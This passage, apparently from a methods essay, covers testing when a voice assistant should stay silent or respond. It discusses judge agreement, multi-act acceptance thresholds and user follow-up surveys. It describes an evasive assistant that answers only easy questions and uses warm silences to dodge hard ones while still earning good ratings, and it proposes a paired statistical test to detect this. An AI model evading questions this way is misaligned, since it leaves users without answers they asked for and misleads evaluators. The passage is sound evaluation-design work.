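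The data on agreement support part of this objection. People judging scenes from *Friends* agreed far more often when someone had addressed the character than when others had only mentioned them. Judges in the study by Tang and colleagues agreed far more often once they knew that the user had asked the assistant to listen. So people can label a moment fairly reliably when someone has asked a question or given an instruction, but much less reliably when they have to guess what the speaker would like.

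Even the boundaries of turns depend partly on judgment, because people mostly agree on when a sound starts and stops but agree less on whether it was a turn. When people re-marked 42 short recordings for Bastani and Modarressi, they placed 86 to 95 per cent of the boundaries within a quarter of a second of the software's. But others who reviewed 11 whole conversations reclassified 18 per cent of the software's turns as backchannels.

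When judges disagree, the test can accept more than one act. Suppose 20 judges hear "and then I didn't go". Eleven would stay silent, seven would say something like "take your time", and two would give advice. The tester could accept any act that at least a quarter of the judges chose, so silence and the short phrase would pass and advice would fail. This cut-off is arbitrary, so the tester should set it in advance and report whether a different cut-off would change the ranking.

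An evasive system could take advantage of this, because silence will often be among the accepted acts. But the tester can still detect evasion without knowing whether any particular silence was correct. Suppose the test contains 40 pairs of disputed moments that differ only in how hard the question is. A system treats both versions alike in 19 pairs, answers only the easy version in 20, and answers only the hard version in one. If difficulty made no difference, the 21 pairs it treated differently should split about evenly. A split of 20 to 1 or more, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 48,000 tests. The pattern is therefore strong evidence of evasion, even though each silence might be defensible on its own.

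This argument holds only if people are equally likely to want a reply to both versions in a pair. "Would she have lived if I'd gone?" may be a man talking to himself, while "How do I register her death?" almost never is. Before the test, judges should rate how likely each version is to be a real request, and the tester should drop pairs with very different ratings. The assistant can then fairly treat some questions as rhetorical, as long as it doesn't do so only when they are hard.

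### Asking the person

Judges can say what they would have done, but only the user knows whether the silence helped. Testers should ask live users afterwards whether they said what they wanted to, whether the assistant cut them off, and whether they gave up on a question. Levitt's method of playing a pause back to the client would also work here, since people may not remember a three-second silence until they hear it again.

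The tester should ask people what they learned from the assistant, as well as for an overall rating, and compare what they learned with what they had asked. The rating alone is not enough, because a warm evasion can be pleasant. Someone who asked whether two medicines are safe together should come away with an answer, or at least knowing that the assistant didn't have one. If people rate the conversation highly but come away with neither, the assistant has probably evaded the question.

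If judges accept both silence and "take your time" at a disputed moment, the tester can run an experiment in which the system chooses between them at random, then compare how people felt and what they went on to say. The clinical studies couldn't randomize responses this way because therapists chose when to stay silent. People would have to consent beforehand, and the system should never choose at random when there are signs of danger.

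The people who leave early are the most important to survey and the hardest to reach. Someone whose question the assistant avoided may leave without filling in the form, so the tester should follow up with everyone who started a conversation and report how many didn't answer. If more people drop out after hard questions than after easy ones, the average rating from those who stayed will make the system look better than it was.
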